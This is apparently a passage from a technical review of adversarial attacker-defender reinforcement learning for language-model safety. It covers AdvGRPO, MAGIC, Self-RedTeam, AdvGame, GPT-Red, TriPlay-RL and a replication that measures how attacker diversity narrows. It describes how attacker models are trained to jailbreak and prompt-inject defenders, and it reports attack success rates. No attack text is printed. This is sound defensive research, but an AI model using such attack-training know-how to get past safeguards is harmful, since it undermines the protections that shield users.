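The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Every prompt must have a safe fallback, some response must reach the maximum M, and the reward must be negative exactly when a response is unsafe, so the judge can never be wrong. The defender must also be able to give some responses a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so if it samples freely, it can always produce an unsafe response and can only approach the guarantee.

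This proof uses only the defender's best responses, so its result would hold equally for a defender that had never trained against an attacker. In Self-RedTeam's proof, by comparison, the defender must be safe on every prompt because the attacker could switch to any prompt that drew an unsafe response. Training against an attacker could still help in practice by supplying the prompts from which the defender learns its best responses, but the theorem doesn't address this.

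*MAGIC* describes the exact equilibrium as generally intractable for large language models and approximates it with GRPO. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward plus a bonus for correct format. In tests that paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training, the attacker improved early on and then made less and less progress. *MAGIC* interprets this as settling into an equilibrium, though an attacker that had merely stopped learning would produce the same pattern. On WildJailbreak, 7.6% of attacks still succeeded against the 14B defender.

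In its own tests, *MAGIC* was much more robust than Self-RedTeam. At 7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against *MAGIC* and 44.2% against Self-RedTeam. The judge was Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied *MAGIC*'s training reward, while Self-RedTeam had trained on WildGuard's verdicts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap narrowed. Plain HarmBench prompts succeeded 13.4% of the time against *MAGIC*, 19.4% against Self-RedTeam and 25.6% against the original model. At 14B, *MAGIC* also reduced helpfulness, lowering the AlpacaEval score from 38.1% to 31.0%, whereas Self-RedTeam scored 42.5%.

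### What the Self-RedTeam results still establish

The improvement over the original models does not depend on the theorem. Both groups of critics reproduced this improvement when they used Self-RedTeam as a baseline. These are attack success rates on WildJailbreak before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Measured by | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 74.2% → 37.2% |
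| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 72.6% | 84.5% → 66.1% |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1% → 44.2% | 58.3% → 40.2% |

All three found a drop, but its relative size at 14B ranges from 22% to 50%. Even the original models' scores differ between rows, so the rates depend heavily on the judge and the test set-up, and only figures within the same row are comparable.

The claim that the attacker must keep learning has less support. *MAGIC* tests an attacker that rewrites prompts but stays frozen, which Self-RedTeam's comparison does not include. At 7B, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender trained with the frozen attacker, compared with 19.8% for the one trained with a learning attacker. But the defender trained with the frozen attacker also answered fewer of the harmless XSTest prompts (81.2% versus 94.5%) and scored lower on AlpacaEval (23.5% versus 33.2%). In that system, the learning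 attacker made the defender more useful but not safer. Self-play's lower attack success rates may therefore come partly from the rewritten prompts, and a Self-RedTeam run with a frozen attacker would show how much.

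## AdvGRPO: alternating blocks after a head start for the attacker

AdvGRPO trains separate attacker and defender models, unlike Self-RedTeam, which trains one set of weights in both roles at once. The attacker trains alone first, and then the two models take turns. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in June 2026 in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The defender is Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Both train only low-rank adapters, and GPT-4.1 scores every output.

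### The head start

When both models start from scratch, the defender dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than finding a strong one. GRPO makes the problem worse because it learns only from reward differences within a group. For each harmful request, AdvGRPO's attacker writes eight prompts. If each had a 2% chance of success and the rewards were all or nothing, 85% of the groups would contain no success, and neither player would learn anything from them. At a success rate of 25%, only 10% of the groups would contain no success. AdvGRPO's rewards are graded, so exact ties are rarer. But when all eight scores are close to zero, GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, which turns small quirks in the judge's scoring into full-sized advantages.

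The attacker therefore first trains for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. The table gives the attacker's success rates against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench before and after this stage.

| Attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, single prompt | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| 14B, single prompt | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 9B reasoning model, single prompt | 0.5% | 71.0% |
| 7B, conversation | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| 14B, conversation | 60.0% | 91.0% |

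In a conversation, the attacker sees each reply before it writes the next message, and each message earns its own reward. The 14B conversational attacker succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had never trained on.

The head start does more than overcome refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a version of the 14B model that had already been trained not to refuse. With a single prompt, this version succeeded 25.5% of the time, less often than the ordinary model did before training.

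### What each player maximises

The attacker has two rewards. The attack reward A measures how fully the defender's response meets the harmful request, and the prompt reward P measures the quality of the attacker's own text:

$$A=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},\qquad P=\frac{f\,(s+h)}{200}$$

GPT-4.1 scores each component from 0 to 10. The components of A are how closely the response follows the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The components of P are the prompt's faithfulness to the original request (f), its adherence to the instructed strategy (s) and its coherence (h). Because a and f multiply the other components, an off-topic response or prompt scores zero. Reasoning attackers get an additional reward, T, for concise and committed private reasoning.

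For harmful requests, the defender receives 1 − A. For harmless ones it receives a helpfulness reward, H = ad/100. The two objectives are

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}}\big[\text{GDPO}(A,P)\big]$$

$$\max_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}}[1-A]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}}[H]$$

where o is a request, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}$ are the harmful and harmless datasets, and GDPO(A, P) stands for the weighted combination explained below. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the defender's two terms without α and apply it through the make-up of each batch.

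Only H penalizes blanket refusal, because a plain refusal brings A down to zero. But AdvGRPO gives its defender the harmless requests unchanged from the dataset, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker also rewrites harmless prompts to look suspicious. AdvGRPO's defender can therefore get a perfect score in training by refusing anything that resembles the attacker's writing.

| Setting | Attacker | Defender |
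|---|---|---|
| Channel weights w | 1.0 for A, 0.5 for P, 0.5 for T | equal for 1 − A and H |
| Adversarial share α of each batch | 1 | 0.5 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Steps per turn N | 10 | 10 |
| Learning rate in joint training | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ |

The difficulty coefficient λ is nominally 1 when α is 0.5 and the channel weights are equal, but it can drift during training. If the defender refuses every attack in a group, that group contributes no gradient, so the harmless requests make up a larger part of the update than expected from α.

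The attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps at a time, for up to 500 steps. Early on, the attacker earns high rewards and the defender does poorly. The rewards then fluctuate and settle near the end. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the version of the defender saved when the attack reward first levels off, because they expect further training only to overfit it to a narrow range of attacks.

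### Adding rewards before or after normalising

GRPO can combine A and P in two ways, and the choice determines whether their weights reflect their actual relative influence. Suppose the timetable questioner writes four questions about the same train. A is how wrong the timetable model's answer is, and P is how much the question resembles one a passenger would ask. As in AdvGRPO, A has a weight of 1.0 and P has a weight of 0.5.

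| Question | A | P | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.87 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.12 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.12 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.87 | −0.45 |

The standard deviation across the four questions is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for P. Adding the weighted rewards gives totals of 1.2, 1.3, 0.4 and 0.5. After GRPO normalises these totals, A accounts for ±0.99 of each advantage and P for only ±0.12, a ratio of eight to one, although the weights are two to one. The advantage for question 1, which is damaging but unnatural, is 78% of that for question 2, which is both damaging and natural. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music notation into programs, also advises against plain sums because components with high variance can dominate.

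GDPO normalises each reward first, so A and P both become +1 or −1. The weighted sums are then 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. A second normalisation, over the whole batch (here just these four), rescales the sums without changing their proportions. A now counts exactly twice as much as P, and question 1's advantage is a third of question 2's.

*GDPO* addresses a different problem. With two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, ordinary GRPO gives the better output an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one more test than the other output or two more. Normalising each reward separately raises the advantage for passing two more tests to 1.41. Dropping the division by the standard deviation is not a good substitute, since in a tool-calling experiment it produced a model that never used the required format, compared with 80.66% correct formatting under GDPO.

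Normalising restores the stated weights, but the model may still not prioritise the rewards accordingly. *GDPO* reports that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models tend to pursue the easy one almost regardless of its weight. In training on mathematics problems, cutting the weight on a length limit from 1 to 0.5 changed the rate of overlong answers by about one percentage point or less. A clear effect on the harder problems appeared only at 0.25. Giving the easy reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. AdvGRPO's P is probably easier to earn than A, and the attacker receives it even when the attack fails. This gives a struggling attacker something to learn from, but in a group where every attack fails equally, P alone determines the advantage, much as the bonus did in Wang's experiments.

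Each of the defender's groups contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so it has a single reward that no other reward can outweigh. GDPO therefore matters mainly for the attacker.

### Effects on the defender

The first four rows below are attack success rates, the next two are the shares of harmless prompts that the model answered, and the rest are scores for general ability. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts found in public use.

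| Test | Untrained defender | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 51.5 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
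| ARC-C (reasoning) | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Training against the stronger attacker produced a defender that was more robust but also refused more harmless prompts, although each column comes from a single run. The over-refusal is largest on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which imitate attacks. This is consistent with a training set in which only harmful requests were written in the attacker's style.

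General ability hardly changed. None of these tests measures the quality of ordinary conversation, however, which is where Self-RedTeam lost most without chat data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their defender answers more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the defenders from Self-RedTeam (82.8%) and AdvGame (81.2%), another system that trains separate attacker and defender models. They took both figures from the AdvGame paper, where the same Qwen model scored only 82.4% before training. Each method changed the XSTest score by at most two points from the starting score in its own paper, so the apparent advantage comes from the test set-up.

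### Removing one component at a time

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing one at a time and training each variant for 300 steps with three random seeds. The figures are means and standard deviations across seeds.

| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
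| Weighted sum instead of GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 96.8 ± 2.1 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |
| Turns of one step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 96.3 ± 1.0 | 73.5 ± 0.1 |
| No head start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | 96.9 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |

The removals hurt safety but not usefulness. XSTest compliance rose by about one point each time, and MMLU changed by at most 0.2. Without the head start, the attack success rate rose by 10.3 points on WildJailbreak and 6.5 points on DAN. Without GDPO, it rose by 8.6 and 4.4 points, respectively. Shortening the turns to one step raised it by 5.3 points on DAN but only 1.1 on WildJailbreak.

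These differences are uncertain. On WildJailbreak, the gap is about one standard error for the head start and slightly less for GDPO. The clearest result is the head start's 2.2-point difference on HarmBench, about two standard errors. The spread on WildJailbreak roughly tripled when either component was missing, so the head start and GDPO may mainly prevent occasional bad runs.

The effect of the head start is also hard to separate from the effect of extra training. An attacker without the head start trained for 200 fewer steps and never trained against GPT-4.1. A fairer test would give both attackers the same total number of steps.

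The results for turn length neither confirm nor contradict the finding from the two-parameter game that longer turns lower the stability limit. At such a small learning rate, ten steps probably leave each player far from its best response. The variant with one-step turns still alternates, and no run updated both models simultaneously. The ablation also did not vary α, w or β, so it gives no evidence that the published values are better than others.

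### Two remedies for narrowing attacks

As training went on, the attacker settled on a small set of approaches. Researchers often measure a language model's variety by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping entropy high in 14B attackers trained for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1.

One was a bonus for entropy over the first five tokens of each prompt, which set the approach of the attack. The bonus applied only when entropy fell below a cap, and its coefficient grew when the attacker's rewards were low. With a maximum coefficient of 0.1, entropy did not collapse, but at 0.15 the bonus outweighed the attack reward and the attacker wrote incoherent text.

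The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates whether each word's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates to balance them. It held entropy steady, but the correction never exceeded about 12% because the updates were already nearly balanced.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
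| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety a little but lowered attack success by ten points, while OPEFO changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that the bonus had mostly varied the surface of the attacks. Word-level entropy can stay high despite this kind of narrowing. For example, the timetable questioner could phrase its question about the 00:10 train in fifty ways without ever asking about another train.

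The reward explains why the attacker narrows. Whatever approach works reliably earns the most, and nothing pays the attacker for trying another. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow attacks are why DAN prompts still succeed against the defender about a quarter of the time. They suggest a separate reward for new strategies, varied instructions for the attacker, or a pool of different defenders, but tested none of these. Their comparison also used a frozen defender, the condition in which Self-RedTeam's attacks narrowed most, so it may overstate the narrowing in joint training. (The next section covers a replication that measured how far attackers narrow.)

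### Why GRPO failed in AdvGame

The AdvGame paper, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), reported that GRPO was unstable, with erratic rewards and a weaker defender, and recommended preference methods such as DPO instead. The table compares attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. The two papers graded responses differently, so the changes are a better guide than the final scores.

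| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 31.6% → 14.9% | 69.6% → 22.3% | 36.3% → 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO, numerical scores | 31.6% → 14.1% | 69.6% → 30.8% | 36.3% → 20.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO, no moving average | 31.6% → 19.9% | 69.6% → 49.5% | 36.3% → 25.0% |

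AdvGRPO did better than AdvGame's GRPO version on all three benchmarks, though on WildJailbreak the relative reductions are similar (75% and 68%). AdvGame with DPO made larger relative reductions than either.

Several differences could explain why GRPO worked for Microsoft. AdvGame updates both models in every step and gives its attacker no head start. Its GRPO version takes a single numerical score from a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-32B, whereas AdvGRPO builds its scores from several graded components and normalises each reward separately. AdvGRPO's own ablation narrows this down somewhat. Training stayed stable without the head start, without GDPO and with one-step turns, so no one of these three is essential for stability. (The measure of stability was whether the defender remained helpful, however, and Paulus and colleagues were describing unstable rewards.)

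The judge seems the most likely single cause of the difference. AdvGame's DPO version normally uses the judge to pick the better of two responses. When Paulus and colleagues used it to give numerical scores instead, the HarmBench success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, almost the same as with GRPO. Generating the training text with the current models, instead of slowly changing averages of them, harmed the results even more. But AdvGRPO also trains on text from its current models, so that choice alone cannot explain the difference. Nobody has run AdvGame's GRPO version with AdvGRPO's judge, or with strictly alternating updates. Paulus and colleagues say that better rewards or settings might make GRPO work.

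### Deployed models

OpenAI trains production models against learned attackers. The attacks are mainly prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in a web page, e-mail or other material for an AI agent to read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. According to TechInformed, OpenAI then trains updated versions of the agent against the newly found classes of attack.

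*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a population of defenders, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. It receives a reward for a successful attack, but none if the attack breaks the rules of the scenario. Defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so they can't get the reward by refusing the task.

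In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses helped. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, the attacks it found for one model often failed against the others, so it had learned to adapt to its target. This supports Microsoft's untested suggestion to train against a pool of defenders, though at a very different scale.

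In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers. Similarly, in AdvGame, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6% when the attacker learned only the output format during training, and 8.5% when it kept learning to attack. Later versions of OpenAI's attacker also beat nearly all earlier defenders more often than earlier versions did, which suggests that the attacker was not just cycling through old strategies.

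OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) says that GPT-Red generated attacks for the production model GPT-5.6 only after GPT-Red's own training had finished, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in this contest. Across releases, the two sides therefore alternate in very long blocks. Each attacker trains against earlier production models, and each new production model trains on the resulting attacks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, meaning those placed in the user's own message. Results were worse on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and one domain. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks. OpenAI says its checks found no over-refusal or lost capabilities, but its announcement gives no figures.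 SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several messages.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Wallace and colleagues' description of the algorithm and training run gives a loss weight, a KL coefficient or an update ratio. The description lists past models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders in the final run but omits the number of steps each side took. AdvGRPO's published settings come from a 7-billion-parameter defender, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's settings are similar.

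## A replication that measured how far the attacker narrows

AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few approaches during training, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured its variety only against a frozen defender. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a November 2026 experiment by Chris Tava of Microsoft, tracked the narrowing while both models were learning. By the end of three runs, the attacker had lost 37% to 39% of its initial variety, yet its attacks succeeded far more often than at the start. This form of attacker collapse is easy to miss because the attacker doesn't refuse or write nonsense, and the run looks healthy if only the success rate is monitored.

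### The training cycle

The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B and the defender is the smaller Phi-4-mini, each with a low-rank adapter. Each cycle has the two attacker jobs and one defender job described earlier. Each attacker job includes 16 attacks on each of 96 behaviours. An attack scores 1 if the judge rules that it succeeded and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for quality or novelty.

DPO trained the defender on up to 64 pairs that favoured a refusal over a harmful answer, and up to 32 pairs that guarded against over-refusal. At these maximums, attacks made up two thirds of the defender's data, so λ was about 2. Each run repeated the cycle 12 times, for 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

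### Attack Diversity Retention

After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours that were not in its training data. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a vector that places texts with similar meanings close together. Let d<sub>b</sub>(u) be the average cosine distance between the attacks on behaviour b after update u. (The cosine distance is zero for vectors that point the same way.) Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

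$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept all its initial spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Because ADR compares only attacks on the same behaviour, attacking a wider range of behaviours does not raise it. If the timetable questioner once asked about the 00:10 train in eight different ways and now asks nearly the same question eight times, its ADR is low even if it also asks about many other trains.

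Tava fixed the criterion for narrowing before training. ADR and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacks had to remain effective. The share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded had to rise by at least ten percentage points. Tava measured this rise against the untrained defender so that the defender's progress could not hide the attacker's. The criterion also limited invalid attacks and over-refusal, and required the attacks to cover nearly all behaviours and the defender to complete at least two updates.

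### Falling variety and rising success

Each cell gives ADR with its 95% interval, followed by the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded.

| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1; 4% | 1; 0% | 1; 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18); 42% | 0.84 (0.77–0.93); 4% | 0.79 (0.71–0.87); 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754); 92% | 0.77 (0.69–0.88); 38% | 0.79 (0.70–0.89); 58% |
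| Round 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70); 85% | 0.61 (0.54–0.68); 58% | 0.63 (0.57–0.70); 77% |

No run met the criterion at round 4 or 8, although Run 1 missed it by only 0.004 at round 8. All three runs met it at round 12. By then, at least one attack in eight succeeded on each behaviour.

Variety did not fall steadily. ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update in Run 1 and to 1.66 after the second in Run 2, while in Run 3 it started near 1 and then declined. Later in Run 1, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, then fell again. A single check can therefore overstate or understate how far the attacker has narrowed.

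Tava also sorted the successful attacks automatically into seven broad strategies. The strategy that came to dominate accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But Run 3 ended with four strategies that each accounted for 17% to 32% of successes, yet its ADR was as low as in the other runs. An attacker can evidently narrow within its strategies while using several of them.

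Part of the fall in ADR occurred because the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. Longer attacks on the same behaviour tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADR values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so none of the three runs would have met the criterion on this measure.

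The timing of the stop also weakens the result. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing intervals below 0.75 in all three runs at update 22. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The intervals also reflect only variation among the 25 behaviours that had enough valid attacks to compare, not variation between training runs.

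### Four stabilisers and a rule for stopping

Tava wanted to measure narrowing in an attacker that was still working, so the training procedure included four stabilisers.

| Stabiliser | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Constant normaliser | Divides each attack's loss by 300 instead of by its length in tokens | Dividing by length weakens the penalty on long failures, which encourages longer texts |
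| Bounded update | Skips a job with fewer than 64 usable attacks, and uses at most 512 | A handful of attacks should not determine an update, and too many steps carry the attacker far from the model that wrote them |
| Warm-up | Raises the learning rate gradually over the first four steps of each job | Each job starts a new optimiser, whose running averages are unreliable at first |
| Ratio clipping | Removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% within a job | Large changes on old data can destabilise the attacker |

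The constant normaliser removes one incentive for length, but the attacks still grew longer, possibly because longer attacks succeeded more often.

A separate rule would have stopped any run in which the attacker had plainly broken down, and counted that run as failing the criterion. The rule applied if more than 20% of attacks were invalid in three successive attempts, or if six successive attempts had too little signal for an update. It also applied if the share of behaviours with at least one success in eight attacks had reached 50% and then stayed at or below 10% for four checkpoints. No run triggered the rule, so these attackers narrowed without any of the failures it detects. Tava did not run a version without the stabilisers, so their effect on diversity is unknown.

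### Why a weak attacker may learn nothing

If each of 16 attacks succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that they all succeed or all fail, and so give GRPO no signal, is

$$P_{\text{no signal}}=p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$$

In the first three updates, the median success rate was 4.2%. At that rate, the formula gives 0.50, so half the groups give the attacker no learning signal. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of informative groups. When the success rate p is small, this share is roughly the group size times p, so doubling the number of attempts per group nearly doubles the share for a very weak attacker. *DRIFT* (2026) states that a group is most likely to be informative when each attempt has an even chance of success.

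The reported shares of informative groups are lower than the formula predicts. Early in training, the share was 39%, but the formula predicted 50%. By the last three updates, the median success rate was 40.1%, so almost every group should have been informative, but the reported share was 89%.

Unequal difficulty probably explains the gap. The formula uses one p for every behaviour, but some behaviours are much harder to elicit than others. The share of informative groups is a concave function of p, so averaging it over unequal behaviours always gives less than its value at the average p. For example, if 53% of behaviours had a success rate of about 8% and the rest were never elicited, the average would still be 4.2%, but only 39% of groups would be informative. At the end of training, the gap could be explained if 11% of behaviours failed every time or succeeded every time. Success rates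 for individual behaviours would test this explanation, but Tava did not report them.

Informative groups also differ in the size of their updates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this size is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G, where k of a group's G attempts succeed. With 16 attempts, this is 0.24 for one success and 0.50 for eight. But a lone success receives an advantage of +3.87, while each of the 15 failures receives −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that in reasoning tasks, a rare success may receive this large weight even if it was luck. One lucky attack or one mistake by the judge could likewise strongly affect what a weak attacker learns.

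Tava's attacker did not stall, even without a head start like AdvGRPO's. With 96 behaviours per job, the 39% of groups that were informative still supplied about 600 usable attacks, more than the cap of 512. If all behaviours were equally hard, the typical job would have too few usable attacks only if the success rate fell below about 0.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging the share of uninformative groups from the first step and using a reward with more than two values, such as AdvGRPO's graded scores.

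### The same attacker against a frozen defender

The three runs could not show whether training the defender caused the narrowing or slowed it, because every run trained both models. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added the missing comparison with three new runs. One trained both models, one froze the defender, and one trained both models with the attacker's learning rate halved. The success rates in the table cover all attacks and were measured against the untrained defender.

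| | Both trained | Frozen defender | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, update 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ADR, update 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Success rate, update 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success rate, update 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Training attacks with the commonest four-word opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

Training the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The run that trained both models ended with a lower ADR than the three original runs had at the same point, so a lucky stopping time is unlikely to explain the original result.

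Halving the learning rate seemed to preserve variety mainly because the attacker had learned less. Among checkpoints where 40% to 60% of attacks succeeded, the slower attacker's ADR was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 for the attacker in the run that trained both models at the full rate. This comparison uses only a few checkpoints per run.

Each condition was run only once, so chance could account for part of the early difference. The frozen-defender run and the run that trained both models had identical settings until after update 2, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then. The KL estimate for the first attacker updates averaged 192 in the frozen-defender run and 2.2 in the other, so warm-up and clipping did not prevent every large jump.

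The trained defender also seems to have put little pressure on the attacker. Late in training, between 57% and 65% of attacks succeeded against it, about the same as the 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. Each defender update took about 12 optimiser steps, while two attacker jobs together usually took about 128, so the nominal update ratio of two to one was closer to ten to one in steps. A defender that trained longer might delay the narrowing further, or even prevent it.

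### What drives the narrowing

The reward is the most likely cause of the narrowing, as Bullwinkel and colleagues had argued. In all 72 attacker updates of the original runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just trained. GRPO raises the probability of attacks that succeeded, so each batch should be more similar to the successful attacks in the previous one.

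Tava ruled out the cap of 512 attacks as a cause of the narrowing, because the selected attacks were as varied as the rest. Lone successes don't fully explain it either. Groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates but only 2% to 8% in the last three, yet the attacks kept narrowing. Tava did not change the reward, so the proposed cause has not been tested directly.

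The KL penalty may also affect how far the attacker narrows, though neither study varied it. Tava set β to 0.005, compared with 0.1 for AdvGRPO's attacker, which left Tava's attacker freer to concentrate on the attacks that work.

### TriPlay-RL and its third role

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attacker stayed diverse. The system trains three separate copies of a Qwen3 model as attacker, defender and evaluator. In each cycle, GRPO updates the attacker for 200 steps, the defender for 50 and the evaluator for 50.

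The evaluator classifies each response as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the defender earns −1, 0 or +1 respectively, so refusing everything is not the best strategy. The evaluator learns from labels that several other models voted on. On a test set that Tan and colleagues built, the trained 14-billion-parameter evaluator was right 98.2% of the time, but the 8-billion-parameter one only 64.3%. In smaller versions of the system, both players therefore train on rewards that are often wrong.

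The attacker's reward combines its success against several defenders, a bonus for keeping the original request's meaning, and a penalty for attacks that resemble earlier successful ones in wording or embedding. Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, stopped training the other two roles, or did both. Diversity is one minus an average of wording overlap and embedding similarity. The last two columns give attack success rates against a weaker and a stronger model.

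| Attacker's training | Diversity | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roles trained, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| All roles trained, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker only, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker only, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training the other roles made far more difference than the penalty did. Without either safeguard, the attacker repeated fixed templates that nearly always worked on the weaker model and almost never on the stronger one. The paper's text gives the attacker's success rate against Llama as 2.8%, but the table gives 0.2%. The evaluator's contribution is unclear because it was never frozen while the defender kept learning.

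A diversity penalty also carries some risk. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a similar term made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's and helped on unfamiliar tasks, but that it made training collapse with some settings.

### Whether the results conflict

ADR compares attacks on one behaviour, while TriPlay-RL scored the diversity of 1,000 attacks together, so differences in subject can raise its score. Half of that score also depends on wording. In Tava's follow-up, a measure of shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value while the distance between embeddings fell by up to half. Giving wording half the weight could therefore hide much of the narrowing that ADR detects. TriPlay-RL's published formula also has a sign error that would give values above 1, so the reported scores must come from a corrected version.

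The larger problem is that Tan and colleagues do not report a score for the untrained attacker, so 0.588 could mean that the attacker kept nearly all of its variety or lost a large part. Their table shows that training all three roles preserves more variety than training the attacker alone. Self-RedTeam likewise reports that self-play produces more diverse attacks than training against a static defender. By that standard, Tava's follow-up would also have looked like a success at update 12, when the attacker facing a learning defender was 80% more diverse than the one facing a frozen defender. By update 24, the difference was only 6%.

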